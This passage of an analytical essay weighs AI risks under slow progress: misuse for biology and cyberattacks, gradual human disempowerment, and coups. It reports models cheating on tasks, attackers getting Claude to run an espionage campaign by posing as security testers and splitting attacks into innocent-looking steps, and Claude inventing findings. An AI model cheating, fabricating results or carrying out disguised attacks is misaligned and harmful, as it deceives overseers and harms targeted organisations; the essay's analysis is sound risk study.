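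Cheating by AI models shows a similar weakness in incentives. According to a commenter on Harms's post, developers knew that models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on tasks, but could not fix the problem quickly enough and released them anyway. The commenter thought that the problem had improved since and would mostly keep improving until AI became superhuman. Another participant concluded from the past record that the technical problems might pose little danger, but people could still fail through laziness or the pursuit of power.

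Even clear failures can go unnoticed, as some of the Claude break-ins of 2026 did. Those break-ins also happened during tests, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks arise in deployment rather than development.

Gradual progress gives people more time to gain experience with AI, but also more time to become dependent on it. The more a country's hospitals, companies and armed forces rely on AI, the harder it is to switch off a faulty system. In the discussion of Harms's post, one commenter made a rough guess that more than 10% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rested on AI, and expected a ban on further development to cause a crash. Another replied that AI had supported far less of the stock market five years earlier, yet people were already citing its share as a reason not to stop.

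Complacency may be the greater danger. Harms thinks that a long period with weaker AI would help "as long as we aren't lulled into a false sense of security". He already sees a steady trickle of warnings, but none alarming enough to make most developers change course. Surviving a run of small failures can teach people how to prevent a large one, but it can also convince them that failures are survivable.

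The slowdown argument encourages the second lesson. Gradual progress plausibly gives people time to investigate failures, improve safeguards and withdraw dangerous systems. But if officials decide that gradual progress makes this work unnecessary, they remove the reason to expect gradual progress to be safe. One commenter thought a gradual approach to controlling AI would probably work if people took the engineering problems seriously, but complained that most people who appealed to gradualism were using it as an excuse not to.

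## Can people cause mass harm with AI that improves slowly?

Gradual progress gives developers time to fix models that misbehave. It does less to prevent misuse, because a misused model may work as designed, and the danger comes from the user's intentions.

How much harm people can do with AI depends mainly on how capable the AI is and who can use it. Suppose N people have a model that could help with a certain attack, a share m of them would try it, and each attempt has a chance q of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^(Nm). The formula has no term for how quickly AI became able to help with the attack.

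In an example with invented numbers, 100 million people have the model, one in ten million of them tries the attack, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. That makes ten attempts and about a 1% risk that at least one succeeds. If a better model doubles each attempt's chance of success, the risk rises to about 2%. If the original model instead spreads to a billion people, there are 100 attempts and the risk is about 9.5%, even though AI has not improved.

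Speed still matters indirectly. People who see an ability coming years ahead can prepare for it and lower q, but a sudden jump would leave them no time to do so. Still, most misuse risk is part of s, the chance of catastrophe without a fast takeoff, so evidence that takeoff will be slow leaves most of that risk unchanged.

### If progress stopped tomorrow

Even if AI companies stopped building stronger models altogether, a far bigger slowdown than Sacks claimed, existing abilities would still get cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

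Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test, MATH 500, but only 3.23 a year on another, AIME 2024. The table applies these rates and Epoch AI's to a job that costs $1 million today.

| Years from now | Cost falls 3.23-fold a year | Cost falls 13-fold a year | Cost falls 24.5-fold a year |
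| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $310,000 | $77,000 | $41,000 |
| 2 | $96,000 | $5,900 | $1,700 |
| 3 | $30,000 | $460 | $68 |

Even at the slowest rate, a criminal gang could afford a job in about three years that only a government or a large company would pay for today. At Epoch AI's rate, a teenager could afford it by then.

Halting frontier AI development would probably make costs fall more slowly, since some of the savings come from the same research that produces stronger models. But costs would keep falling, because chips would continue to improve and companies would still want to run their existing models more cheaply.

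Cheaper AI also helps some attackers much more than others. It greatly helps someone who wants to run thousands of hacking agents for weeks. It does little for someone who wants advice on a laboratory problem, because that takes very little computing power and price never held them back.

Open models also spread AI abilities. In his August 2025 post, which Marginal Revolution reprinted, Sacks wrote that open models provide "80-90% of the capability at 10-20% of the cost". He saw this as good for customers who want control over their software, and he hoped more American companies would release such models. But people whose accounts OpenAI or Anthropic would close also want that control.

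The danger from a model with 80–90% of the best models' capability depends on how much capability an attack requires. If only the very best models can help with an attack, open models are safe for now, but they may not stay safe for long. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If that lag holds, abilities that only a few companies control in December 2026 will be available on home computers by about the end of 2027, even if frontier models don't improve in the meantime.

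The balance of power that reassured Sacks increases the risk of misuse. If a hundred groups have a dangerous ability, everyone's safety depends on none of them misusing it.

### GPT-5's biology classification

OpenAI warned about biological weapons when it released GPT-5, the model whose release Sacks and others read as evidence against the doomers. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, OpenAI said it was treating GPT-5's reasoning model as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines a High capability model as one that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

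OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this, but considered it "on the cusp". The company turned on the matching safeguards as a precaution and to prepare for stronger versions. It had already done the same for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent.

The test results illustrate how AI can be dangerous even when its progress stalls. SecureBio, an outside organisation that evaluates biological risks, compared GPT-5's reasoning model with its predecessor, o3. It gave human experts questions matched to their specialities.

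| Test | GPT-5's reasoning model | o3 | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |

GPT-5 scored slightly below o3 on all three tests, so AI had stalled in this narrow field, at least for the four months or so between the two models. But both models scored far above the experts, and a model slightly weaker than o3 can still do nearly everything o3 could.

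Experts still outscored models on some other tests. When OpenAI asked models to find and fix errors in published laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. With its safeguards on, GPT-5 refused every request in SecureBio's longer tests. Those safeguards apply only to people who use the model through OpenAI, so it matters that open models lag a year behind.

Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not established that the model needed stronger safeguards, but could no longer rule out the need. It added filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and tightened security against theft of the model.

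Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and a higher one for novel ones. In its September 2026 system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Speed matters here because evaluators are more likely to notice a model reaching a threshold if it improves in small steps.

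### What happened in a real laboratory

Most of these judgements are based on a model's answers to questions on a screen. AI clearly helps novices with such tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much more AI improves a person's ability to do a harmful task than other available tools do.

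*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI.

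For eight weeks from late June 2025, the participants came to a laboratory for four hours each weekday. They worked alone on tasks that together resembled the steps biologists take to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers had turned off the models' safety filters, so the results can't be due to the filters.

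The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, even though the AI group had GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed, so they overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them.

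In the transcripts, models gave usable step-by-step advice on growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for a harder task. This may help explain why AI helped so little, since a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By the end, people with AI rated its help lower than they had at the start, while people without it had grown more confident that it would have helped.

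This trial is the best evidence against the idea that chatbots had already made biological weapons easy for anybody to produce. It is weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the completion rate from about 7% to 12%, a trial this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

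Other results in the trial point to modest uplift. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

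In the earlier invented example, multiplying each person's chance of success by 1.4 raises the risk from 1% to 1.4% if ten people try, and from 9.5% to about 13% if 100 people do. Uplift of this size is not frightening by itself, but it matters more as more people gain access.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and complete the whole project, probably in secret. But a real attacker could also spend longer than eight weeks, might have some training, and could use better models than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Repeating the trial with late-2026 models and people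 who already have laboratory skills would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

AI can do nearly all the work of a cyberattack on a computer, so attackers don't need laboratory skills. In mid-September 2025, about five weeks after Sacks's post, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

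The attackers pretended to work for security companies and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude found weaknesses in the targets' systems, used them to get in, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

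In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed the result for two to ten minutes. If those figures were typical, one person could supervise roughly 24 to 30 attacks at a time (240 ÷ 10 = 24 and 60 ÷ 2 = 30). The real number was probably lower, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check what it told them.

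Several security experts doubted the account. The researcher Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other organisations recognise the attack. When Senator Chris Murphy raised the alarm, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

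Some sceptics also thought the attack was nothing new. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises their view that AI agents still needed human input for attacks with many steps and were not much more effective than decades-old hacking tools.

The missing evidence is a real weakness, because nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80–90% figure, and Anthropic both sells the model and argues that defenders need it. The complaint about novelty seems less important. Anthropic agreed that the group had mostly used ordinary open-source tools, and misuse can get much worse without new techniques if AI lets more people use the old ones.

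The computer scientist Toby Murray argued in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that even people who found AI hacking "lame" would be foolish to assume it would stay that way. OpenAI's tests soon supported this. In August 2025, GPT-5's reasoning model could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints, and OpenAI rated it below High capability in cybersecurity. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a general-purpose OpenAI model had safeguards for High cyber capability for the first time. That took seven months and a series of ordinary updates. Doubts about what AI agents can do have been mostly out of date since the Claude break-ins later that year.

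### The PHP flaws

Defenders faced a much larger test in October 2026, involving PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed several flaws in PHP in 2024, but the flaws stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, found a way to turn two of them into working attacks. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, had been in the software for more than a decade but became an emergency only once people had tools good enough to exploit them.

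Calif told the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language. The foundation spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October. Many people expected attackers to attack before everyone else could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, and banks in Japan went offline.

The wave of mass break-ins did not happen. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported a day later that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A few attacks later succeeded, and the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six by 29 October, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026).

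Another firm, Dream, described a more serious case, in which a suspected Chinese group combined the PHP flaws with a weakness in Linux. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the group used AI assistance and took full control of 25 servers. Amazon had also detected some attacks before the fixes became public, so a few skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Still, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* agrees with other outlets, which in late October found real attacks but no reported mass exploitation.

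In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". We can't tell from the small number of break-ins, because either months of preparation or an exaggerated threat could explain it. Whittaker, who admitted expecting mass hacks, attributed the small number to careful disclosure but also to luck, since these two flaws were unusually hard to exploit.

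### Can defenders keep up?

PHP is the best example of defenders benefiting from AI. Friendly researchers found a way to exploit the flaws before most criminals did, and software companies had months to act. Governments are trying to repeat this on purpose. Platformer reported in May 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model, then in limited preview, to search for weaknesses in Microsoft products.

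Releasing a model early to defenders works for as long as attackers lack one of similar ability. Epoch AI's figures suggest that this head start lasts at most a year before the ability reaches ordinary computers, and attackers with more money need not wait that long. Its length depends on how quickly abilities spread from the leading companies to everyone else. Slow progress at the frontier does not lengthen it, and could shorten it by making it easier for open models to catch up.

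Maintainers also have to fix the flaws that AI finds. Whittaker notes that reports of PHP bugs are increasing while the number of people working on PHP stays about the same. Suppose AI finds 100 serious flaws a month in a program and its maintainers can fix 60. The backlog then grows by 480 a year, even if AI never improves again.

The one large benefit of slow progress in cybersecurity is that it gives software maintainers time to fix flaws, and this is probably the optimists' best argument. AI at a given level can find only a limited number of flaws in a program. If AI stayed at that level for several years and the maintainers had enough help, they could use the same AI to find and fix nearly all of them, leaving very little for a later attacker with an equally good model to find. In the example, hiring enough people to fix 150 flaws a month would make the growing backlog shrink. If AI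 kept improving quickly, each new model would find more flaws before the maintainers had fixed the last batch.

That argument works best for software that somebody maintains. Many organisations run old programs and install fixes late or never, and Whittaker expected millions of websites and servers to stay vulnerable for some time after October.

Using extra time to build defenses works much less well for biology than for software. A software company can send a fix to a billion computers in a day, but nobody can protect a billion people that quickly. Extra years would let governments prepare vaccines, treatments and better ventilation, which all help, but a pathogen that could kill millions today could probably still kill a great many people in five years. Someone who fails to make one can also try again later with cheaper and better AI.

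The need for laboratory skill partly offsets this. Skill does not become 13 times cheaper every year, and Hong and colleagues found that AI could not replace it in 2025. This obstacle should hold back most untrained people, perhaps for a long time. It protects less against trained biologists, who already have the skill and may need help with only a few difficult steps. It could also weaken if AI systems learn to run automated laboratory equipment, which the trial did not test.

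A decade of slow AI progress gives defenders time to fix software, check orders for dangerous genetic material and stockpile medicines, but it also gives attackers time to get better models. The outcome depends on who uses the time better, and defenders have to use it well in every country and for every important piece of software.

### Which harms could be catastrophic?

No reported misuse of AI has come close to causing a catastrophe, even by the numerical thresholds in some laws. Some kinds of misuse could cause more harm than others.

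| Type of misuse | Worst reported result in these cases | Could it become catastrophic? | Main obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-run espionage | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | Unlikely by itself | AI invents findings, and companies close accounts |
| Attacks on widely used software | 25 servers in one campaign, with no reported mass exploitation | Yes, if attackers disabled essential services for a long time | Fixes, backups and the difficulty of many exploits |
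| Making known biological weapons | No reported attack | Yes | Laboratory skill, materials and model safeguards |
| Designing new biological weapons | No reported attack | Yes, and possibly the worst case | All of the above, and the science itself |

Espionage can do lasting damage to a country but rarely kills large numbers of people directly. Attacks on power stations, water systems or hospitals could kill many people, but to cause a catastrophe, attackers would have to disable many such systems at once and keep them from recovering for weeks. Compromising a few hundred websites would fall far short of that. The PHP episode also showed that defenders can organise quickly when they have warning.

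A contagious disease can spread without further effort from the attacker, who may need to succeed only once. A hacker who wants to damage a thousand companies usually has to break into a thousand networks, or into something they all use. Biological attacks therefore probably make up most of the catastrophic risk from misuse, although AI has so far helped hackers much more than would-be bioterrorists.

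The chance of such an attack is very uncertain, because nobody knows how many people would attempt one, and the only large laboratory trial used novices and models that are now more than a year old. Someone who found that trial reassuring could reasonably put the risk much lower than someone who relied on SecureBio's test scores. But the smaller-than-expected improvement from o3 to GPT-5 does not justify putting the risk close to zero. That would require evidence that models already in use cannot help a skilled person, or that safeguards will still work once similar models run on home computers.

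## Could humans lose control without any AI seizing it?

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), first released that January as *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people could lose control of their future without anyone misusing AI to cause harm and without AI systems taking power, as they do in most stories about misaligned AI. Companies, governments and audiences would replace people with AI one role at a time, because the AI was better or cheaper. People would gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, until they had too little left to win it back.

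This argument assumes incremental progress. AI has to become better than people at most kinds of work, but it can do so in small steps over many years, so the absence of a sudden leap in 2025 is not evidence against the argument. Evidence that AI will permanently stall before it can replace most workers would count against it, but one disappointing model release falls far short of that. A gradual process may also be fairly quick. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites a summary by the writer Benjamin Todd that suggests it could take five to ten years.

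### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions on purpose when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them: companies need workers, and governments need soldiers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underestimate, because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without human work.

Economists often reply that people would keep their jobs, because trade can benefit both sides even when one is worse at everything. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, accepted the principle in a January 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but he pointed out that employing people has costs beyond their wages. Few companies would want to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour. If AI becomes much more reliable than adults, letting a human surgeon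 operate could seem as irresponsible as hiring a child. Even if people could still find work, their wages might not cover their food.

Duvenaud makes a similar argument about the state. He thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for the past 200 or 300 years because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. A government with an automated economy and army could stay rich and strong without educating its citizens or letting them vote. It might even find them a nuisance. If people's only income came from the state, many would become full-time activists for bigger payments, and rulers would have a reason to shut them out of politics.

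Culture is the least obvious part of the argument. In the past, groups with harmful enough customs tended to die out or adopt better ones. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. But AI systems can produce and pass on ideas without growing food or having children, so an idea that harms people could spread without hindering the systems that spread it.

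Competition makes all of this hard to resist, as in Critch's production web. Duvenaud compares the pressure to clickbait, which many viewers regret watching and many producers would rather not make. Giving every producer a perfectly obedient AI would not solve the problem, because long educational videos would still get fewer views. In August 2025, Sacks saw rivalry between AI companies as reassurance that no single model would dominate, but in this scenario rivalry pushes people out.

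### From wages to political power

Losing control in one area makes it harder for humans to keep it in others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country taxes wages and profits at 30%, and AI doubles its national income over some years while replacing many workers.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Profits | 40 | 160 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 60 |
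| Workers' share of taxes | 60% | 20% |

The country is twice as rich, but total wages have fallen by a third. A general strike would now threaten much less of the government's revenue. The government has more to fear from companies, which pay 80% of taxes and can threaten to move abroad. If they get the tax on profits cut to 20%, revenue falls from 60 to 44. That is still well above the original 30, so the government can afford to give in.

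The companies might next ask the government to drop a rule that reserves certain jobs for people. That would lower wages further and start the cycle again. Culture could change in the same direction, because people without jobs may spend more time with AI companions and AI-made entertainment. The companies that sell these also have good reason to present automation as progress.

*Position* (2026), a separate paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, compares such a country to states that live on oil money and so depend little on their citizens' work. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive. It also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The rulers of those two countries have shared enough oil money to keep most citizens fairly comfortable while giving them very little say in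 government. Their example may illustrate gradual disempowerment better than poverty does, since people can lose influence long before they lose their income.

Mowshowitz agrees with the paper's conclusion but doubts that taxes matter so much. He thinks ordinary people's influence depends mostly on what they could do, such as strike or rebel, if a government pushed them too far. AI would weaken that influence too, because an automated economy would keep running during a strike and an automated army might not hesitate to put down a revolt.

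### Erosion followed by a shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a different account of how small changes could end in catastrophe. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal, causes extinction or permanently cripples civilisation.

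In the accumulative case, different AI systems each do local damage, for example to job markets or public debate. The damage spreads to whatever depends on those systems, and separate problems start to make each other worse. Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself, until a fairly modest shock can bring it down.

Kasirzadeh's illustration takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and fake news has made rational debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Earlier disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

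By eroding a society's ability to survive shocks, AI could make collapse much more likely even if shocks became no more frequent or severe. Suppose a healthy society would collapse only after a shock so severe that it has a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year. Its chance of collapsing within 20 years is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. Now suppose AI has weakened it so much that a shock with a 5% annual chance would be enough. The chance of collapse within 20 years is then 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

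Kulveit and colleagues describe people steadily losing influence without any triggering event. The resulting world could be peaceful and enormously productive, with people playing no important part in running it. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the economy and government stop working, and people might control both until the collapse. Slower recovery from blackouts and market crashes would support Kasirzadeh's account, while institutions that recover well without any human help would give Kulveit and colleagues more reason to worry.

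Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can travel, but it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years.

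### Would obedient AI warn its owners?

Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff model discussed earlier, critiqued Kulveit and colleagues in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He doubts that everyone would lose power if AI did what its owners wanted. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. Truthful superintelligent advisers would warn them before they lost control, and so few people should be able to agree on how to prevent it. Davidson guessed that this kind of total disempowerment was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

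Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that loyal AI advisers are "the biggest reason for hope", but gave two reasons they might not be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let citizens' AI help organise serious opposition, which would leave officials with fully loyal AI and everyone else with a restricted version.

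One of Duvenaud's co-authors told Davidson that leaders might even accept disempowerment knowingly. A leader could agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let AI take over. Anyone who refused would have less power in the meantime, which would pressure others to accept. Davidson thought this would still involve misalignment, since a leader with well-aligned AI could hand power to a system that represented the leader's interests.

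Much of the disagreement is about whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter at the same time. A co-author raised this question in the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, using the example of several small states in an arms race. AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make binding threats, and the states with weaker AI might reject any complicated deal for fear of a trick. Nobody has good evidence about this yet.

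Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies whose customers prefer AI that flatters them. The companies gradually stop selling AI that tells the truth about where society is heading, and come to believe their own marketing. He found this more convincing than he expected but still unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects.

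Davidson's most convincing version of how humans could lose control without any AI seizing it needs AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power, much like the systems in Christiano's story about measurable goals. He suspects that this middle ground is unstable, because slightly misaligned AI could spend years of very fast research on making its successors better aligned, unless it was misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

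### Could owners and voters keep control through law?

Davidson's main economic objection is that people can still have an income after they lose their wages. In the example above, the profits of 160 still belong to somebody. People own companies, AI can invest on their behalf, and governments can tax whatever AI earns. He expected humans to keep owning the wealth, though AI would concentrate it among far fewer of them.

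Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A co-author added that people with jobs can recover if someone takes their savings, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. The co-author also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another participant answered that laws restricting investment limit AI at least as much as people, so they would favour well-connected investors over everyone else. That seems right, and it supports Davidson's view that a small elite will more likely end up with most of the power, even if nobody deliberately seizes it.

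Legal ownership may also give people less control than it seems to. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. In the 13th century the king had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money, but today officials collect taxes in his name. Shareholders and voters could similarly keep their formal rights while AI systems made the decisions. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II overthrown. This weakens the example as a precedent for a peaceful loss of control, but the example still shows that a legal title can long outlast the power that came with it.

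Tyler Cowen, who later reprinted Sacks's post with approval, asked when humans were ever in control. He expected "checks and balances forever", because he thought AI systems in China and America were unlikely to join forces against people. Mowshowitz replied that the paper does not assume AI systems work together. People have never collectively controlled history, but societies have needed their cooperation, so those that served people badly enough have tended to break down. AI systems could check one another's power without protecting humans, just as rivalry between humans does not protect monkeys.

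### Could people reverse it?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases where people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Delegation alone does not qualify, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains how people might lose that power. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can remove it from markets or essential services without risking a collapse, much as a country cannot switch off its power grid. Removing it from the armed forces would leave the country exposed to its rivals. These are good reasons to expect that reversal would be damaging, but they do not show that it would be impossible.

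Davidson thinks people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it happens, when they will understand it better and have powerful AI to help, so he suggested leaving most of the work until later. Mowshowitz also likes the idea of asking well-aligned AI for a solution, but warns that people may take irreversible steps before they ask. He quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who thought in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control could be one to five years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. On those estimates, people would lose the ability to prevent extinction years before it happened.

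In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing feedback that makes things worse while ignoring feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs and political influence tend to fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the people AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. A global, permanent loss of influence would also have to overcome very different institutions. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly.

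This is a serious gap in both accounts, though resistance does not always work. Jedlička admits that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, and notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolution. He also does not think resistance makes the future safe. He thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

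### What do current figures show?

The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. By its figures, 2026 was on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share was below half.

Kulveit and colleagues would expect workers' share of national income to fall, but a fall does not show that AI is disempowering people. The share was already falling in the 2000s, long before useful chatbots existed, and economists have blamed many other causes, including foreign competition and weaker unions. It can also fall while workers get richer. If national income rises from 100 to 106 and total pay from 50.6 to 52.6, workers earn about 4% more, but their share drops from 50.6% to 49.6%. The measured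 share also leaves out self-employed people's earnings, and some profits go to ordinary people through their pensions.

It also measures income rather than influence. Stronger evidence would be a share that fell fastest in the industries that had automated most, and signs that governments were paying less attention to workers as a result. But the cause people believe in may matter more politically than the true one. Jedlička argues that layoffs could turn people against AI even if bad management was responsible.

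Data on how people use chatbots have a different limitation, which is that they don't show whether people are losing political influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at real conversations for signs of what it calls situational disempowerment, such as AI distorting a person's beliefs or values. It does not treat deferring to AI as harmful in itself, and it describes the process in Kulveit and colleagues' paper as more permanent and structural. People could lose political influence while getting excellent advice from chatbots, or keep it despite getting terrible advice.

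AI leaders have also argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expected this and in many cases favoured it, while Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, supported keeping humans in charge. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will.

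There is a reasonable case for handing some decisions to AI. Davidson argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to give control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. But one of Kulveit's co-authors fears that the idea of giving AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible, will prevail whether or not the AI deserves it.

Much of governing consists of tasks, such as drafting laws, assessing taxes and deciding who qualifies for benefits, so letting AI complete enough of these tasks could amount to letting it govern. Officials could have a good reason to delegate each one, and voters might never get to decide whether AI should do all of them.

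## Could a small group take power without a fast takeoff?

Automating a government or an army task by task could also help someone take power on purpose. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person or a few seize control of an established democracy. Davidson studies both takeoff speeds and coups at Forethought, the research institute that published the paper, and discusses the paper in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

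Coup plotters have always needed many other people to cooperate. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree, which lasted about six hours.

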